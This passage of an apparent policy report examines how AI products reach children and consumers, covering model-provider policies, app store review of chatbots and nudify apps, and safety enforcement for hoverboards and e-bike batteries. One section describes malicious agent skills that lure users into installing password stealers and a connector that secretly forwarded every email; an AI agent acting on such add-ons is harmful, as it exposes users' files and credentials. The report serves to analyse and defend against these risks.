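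Stricter policing would also give providers more power over firms they compete with. OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025, so it competes with the homework tutor and could also supply the tutor's model. If the tutor's maker had to submit its system prompt, test results and plans for approval, it would be giving them to a competitor that could cut off its access to the model.

Usage policies already protect the providers' business. OpenAI forbids customers from using its models' output to train substitutes for those models, and Anthropic forbids training on Claude's output without permission. OpenAI defends its rule by arguing that such training can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. That may well be true, but the rule also protects OpenAI from competition, and a customer cannot tell whether safety or competition mattered more in a given case.

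A provider could reduce this risk by asking only for what it needs to know. It needs the users' ages, the product's general purpose and the name of someone to call, but not the teacher's worked solutions. It could also withhold the answers from the staff who build its own products, give reasons for each suspension, and warn a firm before suspending it unless someone is in immediate danger.

An appeal helps only if the answer comes in time. Anthropic promises to reply as soon as it can and asks for patience. OpenAI promises to "work to make things right" if it has made a mistake. Neither company commits to a deadline in the pages where it makes these promises, so a tutor suspended three weeks before exams can't count on an answer before they start.

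## Do app stores catch unsafe AI apps?

A model provider can read a product's traffic but doesn't see its name, screenshots or age rating. Apple and Google see all of these before an app reaches their stores, and they can reject the app or remove it later. But they don't see users' conversations with it. When the homework tutor's firm submits its app, Apple can spot an age rating that makes no sense for eleven-year-olds, but it can't know what the tutor will later tell a child.

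### How an app gets in

The firm uploads the finished app with a description, screenshots, answers to an age-rating questionnaire, details of the data it collects, and notes for the reviewer. Apple scans the app for malware, and a human reviewer examines it. Under Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, the firm must provide a working login, keep its server running during the review and explain any feature that isn't obvious. If the reviewer finds a problem, the firm can fix it and resubmit the app.

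Google Play also combines automated checks with human reviewers. According to The Hacker News (2026), Google planned to add checks on 27 October 2026 that would warn developers about likely problems before they submit an app. Those checks cover access to a phone's contacts and location, so they would not detect unsafe answers from a chatbot.

Both stores trust developers for much of their information about an app. An app's age rating depends on what its developer tells the store about the content. Developers also fill in the privacy label, the summary of data practices that customers see before downloading. Google's *User Data* policy makes developers responsible for the label's accuracy. Once an app is on sale, the stores rely heavily on users, journalists and researchers to report problems the review missed.

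Apple reviewed 9.1 million App Store submissions in 2025 and rejected more than 2 million, or about 22%, according to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026). It cited over 443,000 submissions for privacy violations, 371,000 for copying other apps, spamming or misleading users, and 22,000 for hidden features. It also kept more than 5,000 apps out of its Kids category and closed 193,000 developer accounts over fraud concerns. The $2.2 billion in the title is the value of payments Apple blocked, such as purchases with stolen cards.

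These totals count submissions, so an app rejected four times before it is approved adds four rejections. Apple doesn't report how many apps it rejected because their AI produced something harmful.

### The rules on AI

Google's *AI-Generated Content* policy covers apps with a chatbot as a central feature and tools that make images or video. Developers must prevent their apps from generating anything that Google Play already bans, such as material that exploits children, and must let users report offensive content without leaving the app. Google's *Best Practices to Safeguard AI-Generated Content* advises developers to test their apps and filter both requests and replies, but it leaves the choice of tests and filters to them.

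Apple's rules on AI are scattered through its guidelines. An app may offer a chatbot that runs outside the app, but the developer is responsible for it and must filter objectionable material, respond to reports and be able to block abusive users. The developer must also restrict by age any content that exceeds the app's age rating. MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026) reports that Apple added a tougher procedure in June 2026. When Apple finds banned content made by an app's users, the developer must remove it and submit a plan for improvement, or risk having the app removed from the store.

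On 16 October 2026 Apple extended its rules on user-generated content to apps that create content with AI, according to ConductAtlas. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *苹果App Store新规落地，AI深度伪造迎来最严审核* (2026), says the revised rules specifically mention intimate images shared without consent. A new rule, 2.5.19, also bans hiding an app's real function during review and switching on a harmful one afterwards.

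Both stores also regulate what an app sends to an AI company. Since November 2025, Apple's guidelines have required developers to disclose when they share personal data with "third-party AI" and to get explicit permission first, 9to5Mac reports. Google's user-data policy, including its rules on consent and limits on data use, now also covers other companies' AI services. The tutor app therefore has to show the family a screen naming the provider that will receive the girl's questions, then ask for permission.

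Apple does enforce its version. In *iOS App Review*, a thread on its developer forum, a developer complained that Apple had repeatedly rejected an app because it did not "identify who the data is sent to". But the tutor's app sends the girl's question to the firm's own server, which passes it to the provider. A reviewer watching the phone's traffic would see only the first step. If the firm didn't mention the second, the reviewer could only guess at it from the quality of the app's answers.

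The rules are even stricter for apps in the Kids category, which may not send any personally identifiable information to other companies. A tutoring app in that category would have to remove names and addresses from whatever a child typed before sending the text to the model provider, which is harder than leaving a field off a form.

### Why malware is easier to check

Apple scans the same file that customers install, so any malicious code in that file is present during review and stays there afterwards. To keep the reviewed and installed software the same, Apple forbids apps to download code that adds or changes features. Scanners still miss some malware, particularly new malware.

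App stores may not catch an unsafe chatbot, because a model can answer the same question differently on different tries, so one good answer is weak evidence that the app is safe. Suppose the tutor gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 200. A reviewer who tries ten conversations has about a 5% chance of seeing one. If the tutor's 500 pupils each have twenty conversations a month, it will give about fifty dangerous answers a month. Kumma, the talking bear, behaved worst in long conversations, so a reviewer who asked only a few quick questions would miss even more.

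The tutor can also change after Apple approves it, because its system prompt and model are on servers rather than in the app on the girl's phone. Apple asks developers to describe product changes when they submit an update, but a developer can change the prompt or model without submitting one.

Dishonest developers use the same gap deliberately. In 2025, Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review as ordinary games or utilities, such as calculators, and then changed to commit financial fraud. The new rule 2.5.19 gives Apple clear grounds to expel a developer who does this with an AI feature, but it doesn't help Apple notice the switch. It also doesn't really fit an honest firm whose supplier has changed the model.

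A store can check whether an app has safety controls more easily than whether they work. A reviewer can see in a minute whether there is a button for reporting a bad answer, and can ask how the filter works and who reads the reports. The current rules require roughly this. To find out whether the controls work, the store would have to test the app repeatedly, including after approval.

### An easy test that both stores failed

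Nudify apps, which use AI to undress people in photographs, should be among the easiest unsafe AI apps to catch. Google explicitly bans apps that claim to undress people, Apple bans pornographic material, and a reviewer can test an app with one photograph and a one-sentence prompt. The Tech Transparency Project (TTP), an American research group, ran that test twice in 2026.

The first study, *Broken Promises* by the Tech Transparency Project (TTP), appeared on 27 January. TTP searched both stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress" and tested dozens of the top results, then dozens more apps from a list supplied by the broadcaster CNBC. Using AI-generated photographs of women who don't exist, researchers asked image and video apps to undress the women, and asked face-swap apps to put their faces on naked bodies. They used only free features, and where an app had none, they looked at the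 templates on its home screen.

TTP found 55 such apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store, including 38 that were in both, for a total of 64 different apps. The count includes some that would only put the woman in a bikini or other minimal clothing. Google Play rated the video app DreamFace for ages 13 and up, and Apple rated it for ages 9 and up. Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps* reports that Apple had rated some of the apps for children as young as four.

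In April, the Tech Transparency Project (TTP) investigated whether the stores' own search boxes led people to these apps. For *Dangerous by Design*, it opened new accounts, searched for seven terms, including "deepnude", "face swap" and "AI NSFW", and tested the top ten results for each.

| | January study | April study |
|---|---|---|
| Apps tested | Search results and CNBC's list | Top ten results for seven terms |
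| Undressing apps at Apple | 47 | 18 of 46 tested |
| Undressing apps at Google | 55 | 20 of 49 tested |
| Lifetime downloads | 705 million | 483 million |
| Lifetime revenue | $117 million | $122 million |
| Removed by Apple | 28 (27 by TTP's count) | 15 |
| Removed by Google | 31 | 7 |

The April study looked only at the top of the search results, so the drop from 47 apps to 18 at Apple doesn't show that the store had fewer of these apps. The download and revenue figures cover everything people do with the apps, and many of DreamFace's users were probably making talking avatars. TTP did not measure how often people used the apps to digitally undress real people.

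In April, 31 of the apps had ratings that made them available to minors. Apple had sold advertisements for undressing apps, and these were the first result in three of the searches. When a researcher typed "AI NS", the App Store suggested the search "image to video ai nsfw", which led to several more such apps. Google Play ran an advertisement for an app with a template called "AI remove clothes", whose purpose was clear without testing.

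Several apps from the January report were still on Google Play, though some had changed. DreamFace, the face-swap app RemakeFace and the image generator Collart no longer produced nudes for the researchers, but they would still put a woman in a bikini. TTP considers that a violation of Google's rule against degrading or objectifying people, but the stores seem to apply a different standard. A lawyer for another face-swap app, Reface, told TTP that Google had investigated after that report and found the app fully compliant.

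Apple removed 15 of the apps on the April list, gave the developers of six others 14 days to fix theirs and found no violation in the remaining seven, according to 9to5Mac's *New report claims App Store search suggestions and ads steered users*. Apple also said it had blocked many of the search terms before it received TTP's findings, and it has since blocked more.

Some developers apparently didn't know what their apps could do. The app Uncensored AI sent images to xAI's model Grok and returned a topless picture of the woman in the test photograph. Its developer in Tokyo told TTP, "we had no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content", and tightened the moderation settings. Grok's own app refused to undress women in photographs that TTP uploaded. xAI had evidently found a way to block these requests in its own product, while a small integrator using its model had not. The developer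 deserves only limited sympathy, since the app's name invited such requests. But a store could have alerted the developer to the problem, as TTP did, by testing one photograph before approving the app.

The stores have a lot of influence when they choose to use it. IT之家 reports that earlier in 2026 Apple warned xAI it would remove Grok over sexualised deepfakes, and approved a new version only after xAI added safeguards. San Francisco officials later asked Apple to take down eight apps that could make intimate images without consent. The October rules followed these complaints and TTP's two reports. The EU's ban on nudifier apps does not apply until 2 December 2026.

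### More apps than reviewers can talk to

Apple told developers at its June 2026 conference that they were submitting more than 1,000 apps an hour, according to *Apple needs a better solution for the App Store's vibe coding flood* (Burkhardt, 2026). By October it was reviewing an average of 378,000 submissions a week, or about 2,250 an hour. That was more than double the 2025 average of about 175,000 a week.

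That month, several small and mid-sized game studios complained that approvals were taking weeks instead of a day or two. Mobilegamer.biz's *App Store review times are being dragged down* (2026) quotes one studio whose five apps had waited more than a week at Apple, although Google had approved all five within 24 hours. Another studio described rejections that seemed automated and reviewers who had overlooked its test accounts. Apple replied that reviews took 1.5 days on average and 14 hours for minor updates, but that some new apps took longer because they needed extra scrutiny.

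Both accounts can be true. Apple had given priority to updates of existing apps, and thousands of quick updates can keep the average wait low while a new firm waits for weeks. The studios spoke anonymously and had reason to complain, so they may not be typical. Google's speed isn't necessarily a good sign, since a store can approve apps quickly by checking them less closely.

Apple's reviewers could not have a proper conversation with every app submitted. At an hour each, that would take 378,000 hours a week, or about 9,450 full-time reviewers. But most submissions probably don't contain a chatbot. If the share that do is close to the 9.8% of charting apps that mention AI in Obelisk Club's count, Apple would need around 930 reviewers to spend an hour on each of about 37,000 submissions a week.

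Software could do much of this more cheaply. Automated tests in the study of OpenAI's GPT Store cost a little over a cent per product. At that rate, testing those 37,000 submissions would cost less than $500 a week. Tests a hundred times as long would cost less than $50,000 a week, plus the wages of the people who examined suspicious results. Apple already uses AI to compare apps, find malicious patterns and flag risky changes in updates, but it doesn't mention in its account of that work using AI to hold long conversations with chatbots before approving them.

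### What happened with children's apps

Small developers were putting other companies' technology into children's apps long before foundation models existed. They used software kits, ready-made code that shows advertisements or counts users. A developer could add one in an afternoon without knowing exactly what data it collected.

Reyes and colleagues (2018), in *"Won't Somebody Think of the Children?"*, tested 5,855 popular free children's apps from Google Play. They ran each app on a phone with a modified version of Android, used software to tap around the screen, and recorded what data left the phone. No parent took part, so any app that sent a child's personal data did so without the verifiable parental consent that American law requires.

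About 57% of the apps appeared to violate the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, mostly because of the kits. Many kits had a setting for children's apps that turned off tracking, but developers often left it unused or set it up wrongly. In 19% of the apps, a kit collected identifiers or other personal data even though its terms banned its use in children's products. The toymakers who advertised Google's models for three-year-olds, against Google's terms, made the same mistake as these earlier app developers.

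The apps were in Google's programme for family apps, which required developers to declare that they followed the children's privacy law. Some also had a certificate from a privacy programme approved by the Federal Trade Commission. Reyes and colleagues identified 237 certified apps and found that they did little better than the others. Neither the declaration nor the certificate reliably led anyone to check what data the apps sent from the phone.

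These results are eight years old, and an automated test can't prove that a company broke the law. Google has since tightened its rules so that apps aimed at children may include only kits approved for that use. A store could do something similar with foundation models by listing the ones whose providers allow children's products. This check would be crude, but it would have caught any toy companion app that openly named a forbidden model.

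Privacy labels have a poor record too. The Mozilla Foundation's *See No Evil* (2023) compared the labels of 40 of the most popular apps on Google Play with their privacy policies. It gave 16 apps its lowest grade for large discrepancies and another 15 a middling grade. Only six had labels that closely matched their policies, and three had no label. Many of these apps came from large companies with lawyers, so a three-person firm is unlikely to do better without help. Developers write both the label and the policy, and Mozilla didn't check either against what the apps actually sent, so an app could pass even if both were misleading.

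### Stores for agent add-ons

AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's computer or accounts, now have their own stores for add-ons such as skills and connectors. A skill is a set of written instructions for a task such as preparing invoices, sometimes with small programs attached. A connector links an agent to an outside service such as email. Either can do a lot of damage, because the agent may already have access to the user's files and passwords.

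Early in 2026, Koi Security examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub, a store for the open-source agent OpenClaw. It found that 341 of them, about 12%, were malicious, and 335 of those seemed to come from a single campaign. Many looked like useful tools but told users to install another program first, which stole their passwords. At the time, almost anyone with a week-old account on the code-sharing site GitHub could publish a skill. OpenClaw later began scanning skills for malware.

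Larger surveys found lower rates. Snyk, another security company, scanned 3,984 skills in February and confirmed 76 as malicious, just under 2%. *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu et al., 2026) examined 98,380 skills from two community collections and confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 0.16%. One actor was responsible for more than half of those 157. The studies covered different collections and used different standards of proof, so the percentages are weak evidence of whether the problem was growing or shrinking. A single attacker can also change the rate within days by publishing hundreds of copies of a malicious skill.

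Malware scanners help with the attached programs but are less useful for the instructions. An instruction to copy a folder to a web address may be part of a legitimate backup tool or a theft, depending on whose address it is. Connectors, like chatbots, can also change after someone has checked them. In September 2025 Koi Security reported that an unofficial connector for the email service Postmark had worked normally for fifteen versions before the next one secretly sent its developer a copy of every email.

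A small integrator could easily become a victim. If the maths teacher added a free lesson-planning skill to an agent on her laptop, and the skill was malicious, it could steal the pupils' conversations she reads on Fridays. The tutor itself would have worked properly, and neither Apple nor the model provider would have any reason to notice.

### The commission and the open web

Apple and Google earn little from nudify apps for companies of their size. They take up to 30% of what customers pay inside apps, and TTP suggests that this income may have made them less vigilant. Thirty percent of the $117 million in the January study is about $35 million, divided between the two companies and spread over the apps' whole lifetimes. Apple's annual revenue is more than $400 billion. It would be foolish for either company to risk a scandal for a share of $35 million, especially Apple, which defends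 its control of the iPhone by pointing to the safety of its store.

The commission probably matters more when an app is popular, because removing a best-selling companion app would cost a store steady income and anger many customers, while removing an obscure image editor costs it almost nothing. Advertising gives the stores a second reason to hesitate. But carelessness explains why the stores carried nudify apps at least as well as greed does, since most of these apps were small and the stores removed many as soon as someone sent them a list.

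A developer that can't get into an app store can still use the web. Apple says in its guidelines that "there is always the open Internet". The tutor would work well as a website, with no review or commission, though fewer parents would come across it. Nudify services already operate this way. In July 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, counted 85 nudify websites that together averaged 18.5 million visitors a month.

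In the European Union and Japan, developers can also offer iPhone apps through other companies' stores. Apple still checks these apps, but against a shorter set of rules. In the April 2026 version of the guidelines, that set included the rules on privacy and honest age ratings but not the one on pornography. In October, Apple extended its ban on apps that facilitate human trafficking or child exploitation to these stores, according to IT之家.

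Whether a service is an app or a website still matters to parents. Apple lets them approve every app download on a child's phone, but a child can open a chatbot website without asking unless her parents have also restricted the browser.

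## What keeps unsafe electronics off online marketplaces?

Amazon and other online retailers were selling dangerous products from little-known firms long before AI toys existed. Many were cheap electronics with lithium-ion batteries. A small firm would buy the battery from another company, much as a small integrator rents a model, and build it into a scooter or bicycle. Often nobody at the firm could judge whether the battery was safe.

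Overcharging, damage or a manufacturing fault can push a lithium-ion battery into thermal runaway, a reaction that keeps heating itself until the battery burns or explodes. Hoverboards and e-bikes caused many fires this way, and American authorities tried to stop sales of unsafe ones.

### Hoverboards, 2015 to 2017

Hoverboards, which are self-balancing two-wheeled boards, were a craze at Christmas 2015. They became popular during a patent war, which let dozens of importers into the market, according to Quartz's *Amazon has pulled most hoverboards from its US and UK websites*. Reports of house fires soon followed.

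In December 2015, Amazon suspended most hoverboard models and asked sellers for safety documents. The tests it named included UN 38.3, for transporting lithium batteries, and UL 1642, a battery standard from the American testing company UL (Snyder, 2015, *Amazon Is Cracking Down on Unsafe Hoverboards*). Both tests cover only the battery, and a sound battery can still catch fire if the charger doesn't stop charging it or the hoverboard's circuits draw too much current.

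UL filled this gap in early 2016 with a new standard, UL 2272, which covers the battery, charger and electronics as a single system. The laboratory tests include overcharging the board, short-circuiting it, dropping it and getting it wet. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) later contributed its data on real fires to the standard, according to *Status Report on High Energy Density Batteries Project* (Lee, 2018).

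UL 2272 was voluntary, but the CPSC soon gave companies a strong reason to follow it. Howell (2016), the acting head of its compliance office, wrote to manufacturers, importers and retailers on 18 February that his staff considered hoverboards defective if they didn't meet the standard. The CPSC could therefore seek to seize such boards at the border and recall those already in the country. Howell also reminded companies that they had to report dangerous defects immediately or risk civil and criminal penalties.

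Within days Amazon had stopped selling hoverboards for the second time, and at least one other retailer had stopped too, according to Consumerist's *Hoverboards Vanish From Amazon… Again* (2016). No manufacturer had a UL 2272 certificate then. Ninebot received the first in May 2016, Fox News reports, so for about three months a retailer that insisted on a certificate had no hoverboards to sell.

That July, ten companies recalled about 501,000 hoverboards after at least 99 reports of batteries overheating, smoking or catching fire (Reuters, *U.S. recalls over 500,000 hoverboards over battery fires*, 2016). A recall depends on the company still existing to honour it. Hoverboard LLC had sold about 70,000 Powerboards through Amazon, its own website and mall kiosks for $350 to $1,000 each. It has since gone out of business, and CPSC now tells owners that no remedy is available (*Hoverboard LLC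 Recalls Self-Balancing Scooters/Hoverboards Due to Fire Hazard*, 2016).

The fires became less frequent after the letter. Howell counted 52 in the eleven weeks before it, or about 20 a month. His successor, Kaye (2018), counted 283 fires and cases of overheating between December 2015 and early February 2018. That leaves 231 for the two years after Howell's letter, or about 10 a month. The later count includes boards that overheated without catching fire, so the monthly rate of fires probably fell by more than half.

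The standard may not be the only reason incidents fell. Howell's eleven weeks included Christmas, when many people charged a hoverboard for the first time, and the craze faded afterwards. Kaye adds that the incidents "overwhelmingly" involved boards that did not comply with UL 2272. We would expect this if the standard worked, but also if most of the boards in people's homes predated it. Without knowing how many compliant and noncompliant boards were in use, we can't tell how much safer the compliant ones were.

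Old hoverboards remained dangerous long after shops stopped selling them. In March 2017 two children died in a Pennsylvania house fire that local officials blamed on a charging hoverboard, which did not meet the standard. By late 2022 the CPSC had linked at least 19 deaths to fires in hoverboards, e-scooters and e-bikes, 11 of them to hoverboards, and it wrote to more than 2,000 manufacturers and importers (CBS News' *At least 19 killed this year in hoverboard, e-scooter fires, feds say*).

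### E-bikes in New York City

New York State legalised e-bikes in 2020, as the pandemic was creating a lot of work for delivery riders. Many riders bought cheap bikes and what the New York Daily News (2025) calls "knockoff" spare batteries to keep the bikes running all day.

The city responded with a law, in force since September 2023, that bans the sale or rental of e-bikes, e-scooters and their batteries unless an accredited laboratory has certified them to the relevant UL standard. The city's fire department, the FDNY, has counted the fires and deaths:

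| Year | Lithium-ion battery fires | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 30 | 0 |
| 2020 | 44 | 0 |
| 2021 | 104 | 4 |
| 2022 | 220 | 6 |
| 2023 | 268 | 18 |
| 2024 | 277 | 6 |
| 2025 | 292 | 1 |
| 2026, to mid-November | 423 | 9 |

THE CITY, a local news site, reported the totals up to 2023. The 2025 figures come from Khalifeh's *Battery found at deadly Sunset Park fire days after similar blaze* (2026), and the latest come from Hanssen, Webb and Shwe's *FDNY grapples with lithium-ion danger, EMS shortages and a building collapse* (2026). The count of nine deaths in 2026 seems to leave out six people who died in a Brooklyn fire on 5 November. Firefighters found a lithium-ion battery there but had not yet established the cause.

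The number of battery fires has not fallen in the three years since the law took effect, although the death figures up to 2025 made the law look like a success. Lebowitz (2026) reports in *'Everyone Should Be Furious'* that a third of the 2023 fires happened outside buildings, which leaves about 180 inside. In 2026 there were 161 fires inside buildings by mid-November, so the year is on course for about 180 again.

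The FDNY attributed the lower death toll partly to enforcement, but also to community outreach and a $1 million advertising campaign, according to Peteley. It had been telling people to keep e-bikes outside and never to park one between themselves and the door. That advice could save lives even if the city's batteries were no safer than before. Chance also matters when the numbers are this small, since a single fire in the Bronx in October 2026 killed four people.

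The jump in fires in 2026 also has several possible causes. Daniel Flynn, the FDNY's first deputy commissioner, told Hanssen that much of it reflects better reporting and people throwing batteries in the rubbish. Lebowitz found that batteries had started 87 fires in garbage trucks by October. She also quotes Adrian Kombe, who is developing a device to detect failing batteries and thinks that many are reaching the end of their lives at the same time. A ban on new sales doesn't remove the batteries people already own. The city ran a trade-in scheme for old batteries, but it lasted only one year, according to The Riverdale Press' *Sanchez and city council hold hearing on lithium ion-battery safety* (2026).

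None of these totals separates certified and uncertified batteries, so they can't show whether the certified ones are safer or whether people still buy uncertified ones. The city could learn much more by publishing how many of the burnt batteries were certified.

### Why some shops kept selling them

Many shops ignored the law. In 2024 the FDNY inspected 585 e-bike shops and issued 426 summonses, Peteley reports. In August and September 2026 the city's consumer agency inspected more than 200 shops and found over 130 violations, some for missing safety information rather than uncertified batteries. One Manhattan bike shop burned in December 2024 after the FDNY had visited several times and issued violations and summonses each time (FDNY 2024).

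Suppose a shop makes an extra $100 on each uncertified battery and sells 20 a month, for an extra $24,000 a year. If an inspector comes once a year and imposes a $1,000 fine, the shop loses about two weeks' extra profit, so an owner who knows exactly what the law requires still makes more money by breaking it.

Online sellers are even harder to reach. The city has sent some letters ordering them to stop, but its inspectors can't inspect a warehouse in Shenzhen. Flynn wants Congress to ban imports of dangerous batteries, which would let customs officers stop them before they reach a shop or a delivery rider.

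### What test buyers find

European rules for toys and electrical goods have existed for decades, with detailed standards for laboratories to test against. Consumer groups and trade bodies regularly buy products from online marketplaces to see whether they comply. Most of the products fail:

- In 2020 BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, reported tests of 250 products from marketplaces including Amazon, AliExpress, eBay and Wish. They included electrical goods, toys and cosmetics, and 66% failed.
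- In 2024 Toy Industries of Europe, a trade association, bought more than 100 toys from outside sellers on ten marketplaces. It found that 80% did not meet EU safety requirements.
- In 2025 consumer groups from four countries, including Germany's Stiftung Warentest, bought 162 products from Shein and Temu. The products were USB chargers, baby toys and necklaces. About two thirds broke EU rules, and about a quarter were potentially dangerous.

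These rates don't represent everything on sale, because testers tend to buy the kinds of product they already distrust. A product can also fail for a missing label as well as for an electrical hazard, and Toy Industries of Europe represents established toymakers that lose business to these sellers. Even so, results this bad suggest that the marketplaces do little checking before they list a product.

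Public authorities do the same kind of testing, as part of market surveillance. An official buys a product or takes a sample from a port, a laboratory tests it, and if it fails, the authority can order the seller to withdraw it. European authorities then share the result through the Safety Gate alert system, so an inspector in Portugal can look for a charger that failed in Finland.

Safety Gate is tiny compared with the trade it supervises. It carried 4,137 alerts in 2024, while about 4.6 billion low-value parcels entered the EU, more than a million for every alert. Each alert covers every copy of a product, so this ratio somewhat overstates the gap. But after a marketplace removes a charger, the seller can list it under another brand the next day.

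### What the EU asks of marketplaces

The EU has tried to make marketplaces do more to keep unsafe products off their sites. Under the Digital Services Act, all but the smallest marketplaces must collect a seller's name, address, identity document and payment details before the seller can trade, and make reasonable efforts to check them. They must also design their listings so that sellers can give the required safety information, and randomly check products against official databases.

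Since December 2024, the General Product Safety Regulation has also required marketplaces to act within two working days when an authority orders them to remove a dangerous product, and to deal with other reports of dangerous products within three working days. They must contact buyers directly about recalls. Most products need a responsible company or person inside the EU, so that authorities have someone to pursue when the manufacturer is outside it.

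These rules don't require a marketplace to test products before it sells them, and EU law still forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor everything sellers post. A marketplace is generally not liable for an illegal product until it knows about it, so most of its duties begin after someone else has found the fault.

However, the European Commission can fine the biggest platforms up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for breaking the Digital Services Act. In July 2025 it reached a preliminary finding that Temu had not properly assessed the risk of illegal products on its site. Its evidence included a test-buying exercise, which found that shoppers were very likely to come across baby toys and small electronics that broke the rules. Enforcement of this kind puts pressure on a platform's whole system, which matters more to a company of Temu's size than having to remove a single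 product.

### Amazon as a distributor

American law puts recall duties on manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers. Amazon has long argued that it is none of these when another company sells through its site, even under Fulfilment by Amazon, a programme in which Amazon stores, packs and ships the seller's stock and handles returns. Amazon compared this to the work of a delivery company.

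The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) brought a case against Amazon in 2021 over more than 400,000 products, including faulty carbon monoxide detectors, hair dryers without protection against electrocution, and children's sleepwear that broke flammability rules. Amazon had already stopped selling the products and had contacted buyers, but the CPSC considered its messages and refunds inadequate. In July 2024 the commissioners ruled unanimously that Amazon was a distributor of the products and was legally responsible for recalling them. They ordered specific remedies in January 2025, and Amazon challenged the order in court.

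On 24 November 2026, a federal court in Maryland dismissed Amazon's challenge to the Consumer Product Safety Commission's orders, the agency announced the next day. Amazon may still appeal. It said it was reviewing its options and had already carried out many of the remedies, according to Morningstar's *Judge Dismisses Amazon Challenge to Consumer Product Safety Commission Orders* (2026).

If the ruling stands, customers of a small foreign seller that disappears will still have someone to handle a recall, as long as the goods went through Amazon's warehouses. The case doesn't settle what happens when a seller ships directly to the buyer. It also doesn't cover injury lawsuits, which follow different rules.

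The ruling is much less useful against a chatbot. The CPSC regulates products that can injure people, so it can clearly act against a talking bear with a dangerous battery. It might also be able to act against a bear that tells a four-year-old where to find knives, but it would have to argue that a conversation can be a product defect. That argument would be even harder to make about an app with no physical product.

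The Amazon case also took more than five years. The CPSC can move faster by asking a court to act against an imminently hazardous product, a power Howell mentioned in his letter. In 2026, the government invoked a rarely used provision of consumer law to try to block imports and sales of Lakkzoom water heaters, which had allegedly caused hundreds of fires (Law360's *US Seeks Mandatory Recall Of Immersion Water Heaters*). The regulator's strongest power won't deter many sellers if it waits for hundreds of fires before using it.

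### A clear test and a penalty for ignoring it

Retailers seem to act when they can require sellers to pass a clear test and have something to lose if they don't require it. Amazon first asked hoverboard sellers for paperwork about batteries, and the boards were back on sale within weeks. After Howell's letter, it could ask each seller one simple question, which it didn't need its own engineers to do, and it risked seizures and recalls if it kept selling boards without a good answer.

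Sellers and marketplaces are under less pressure to keep out unsafe products when there is no clear safety test or when they have little to lose by ignoring it. New York's shops had a clear test but often little to lose. The same was true of many of the sellers whose toys and chargers failed in Europe, where the standards were clear but rarely enforced. In December 2015, Amazon had bad publicity to worry about, but no test covered the whole hoverboard.

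The situation around Amazon's new approval rule for AI toys looks more like that of December 2015 than February 2016. The publicity was terrible, but there is no widely accepted test of a toy's conversation that Amazon could require toymakers to pass.

Many hoverboard sellers also advertised a UL-compliant battery pack or charger, and CPSC (2018) warned shoppers that this did not make the whole board compliant. Toymakers that advertise a famous company's AI model invite the same mistake. The model may have passed every test its provider gave it, but none of those tests involved a young child using it in a toy.

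### Why a chatbot is harder to test than a battery

A laboratory can test a hoverboard once because its design stays the same, so later boards should behave much like the sample unless the factory switches to a cheaper battery. Factories do sometimes switch, and quality varies, so certification companies also make repeat visits. Lee adds that smaller manufacturers may struggle to afford the equipment that keeps production consistent. Large companies make mistakes too, and Samsung had to recall its Galaxy Note7 phone in 2016 because of battery fires, which led CPSC staff to suggest revising the standards for phone batteries.

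The homework tutor's model or system prompt can change at any time, so a certificate issued in January could describe a product that no longer exists. A useful certificate would have to name the versions of the model, system prompt and any filters, and expire when one of them changed significantly. If that happened every week, the firm would need 52 tests a year, which is realistic only if software does most of the testing.

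The results would also be harder to interpret. A board that catches fire when a laboratory overcharges it has failed, but a chatbot's answers vary from one try to the next. A test for chatbots therefore needs many conversations, and somebody has to decide what rate of bad answers is acceptable, for example when a toy answers questions about knives.

Fires also leave evidence. A fire marshal can find a charred scooter in a hallway, and Howell could count 52 fires in 24 states before he wrote his letter. When a toy bear tells a child something dangerous, the only record may be a log on the toymaker's server, and the child may not mention it to anyone. No agency has a comparable count of harmful conversations, so a regulator would find it harder to justify a letter like Howell's or to know afterwards whether it had worked.

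AI products have one big advantage over batteries, because somebody can repair or stop them remotely. Hoverboard LLC's customers may still have thousands of Powerboards, and New York's old batteries are still catching fire in garbage trucks. A toymaker that fixes its filter fixes every bear that uses its server, including those already sold. If the toymaker has gone out of business, the model provider can close the toymaker's account, which stops the bears from talking.

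## Does liability work when the firm has few assets?

A remote repair doesn't help a child whom a product has already hurt. Her parents can sue for compensation, and the threat of a lawsuit should also make firms more careful. But both compensation and deterrence depend on the firm having money to lose.

If the parents sue the firm that built the homework tutor for negligence, they must show that it failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. They might argue that a careful firm would have tested how the tutor behaves in long conversations. Under strict product liability, they must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but they don't have to prove carelessness. The two claims overlap in practice because American courts often judge a design by asking whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer.

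### The judgment-proof problem

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed mathematically why neither rule works well against a firm with few assets. Suppose the tutor has a 1% chance of causing $10 million of harm, and $50,000 of testing and filtering would cut that chance to 0.2%. The expected harm (the chance multiplied by the size of the loss) would fall from $100,000 to $20,000, so it is worth spending the $50,000 to prevent $80,000 of expected harm.

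But the firm has only $200,000, so that is the most it can lose. Under strict liability, spending $50,000 would save it only $1,600, by reducing its expected loss from $2,000 to $400.

Negligence gives the firm a slightly stronger incentive to take the precaution. If a court accepts the precaution as reasonable care, a firm that takes it is not liable, even if the harm still happens.

| Firm's assets | Gain from the precaution under strict liability | Gain under negligence |
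|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $1,600 | $2,000 |
| $1 million | $8,000 | $10,000 |
| $5 million | $40,000 | $50,000 |
| $6.25 million | $50,000 | $62,500 |
| $10 million | $80,000 | $100,000 |

A firm that cared only about money would need at least $5 million in assets before the precaution paid for itself under negligence, and $6.25 million under strict liability. But MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that strict liability can produce more care than negligence when precautions cost money, whereas Shavell had treated care as effort.

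Real founders also care about their reputations and about children, so the maths teacher might pay for the tests anyway. But she would do so out of conscience, and the tests would cost a quarter of the firm's assets.

Shavell's remedies include compulsory insurance, a minimum level of assets, direct safety regulation and criminal penalties. Another is to extend liability to someone who has money and some control over the firm. For an AI product, that could be the model provider or the marketplace.

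### Suing the company behind the model

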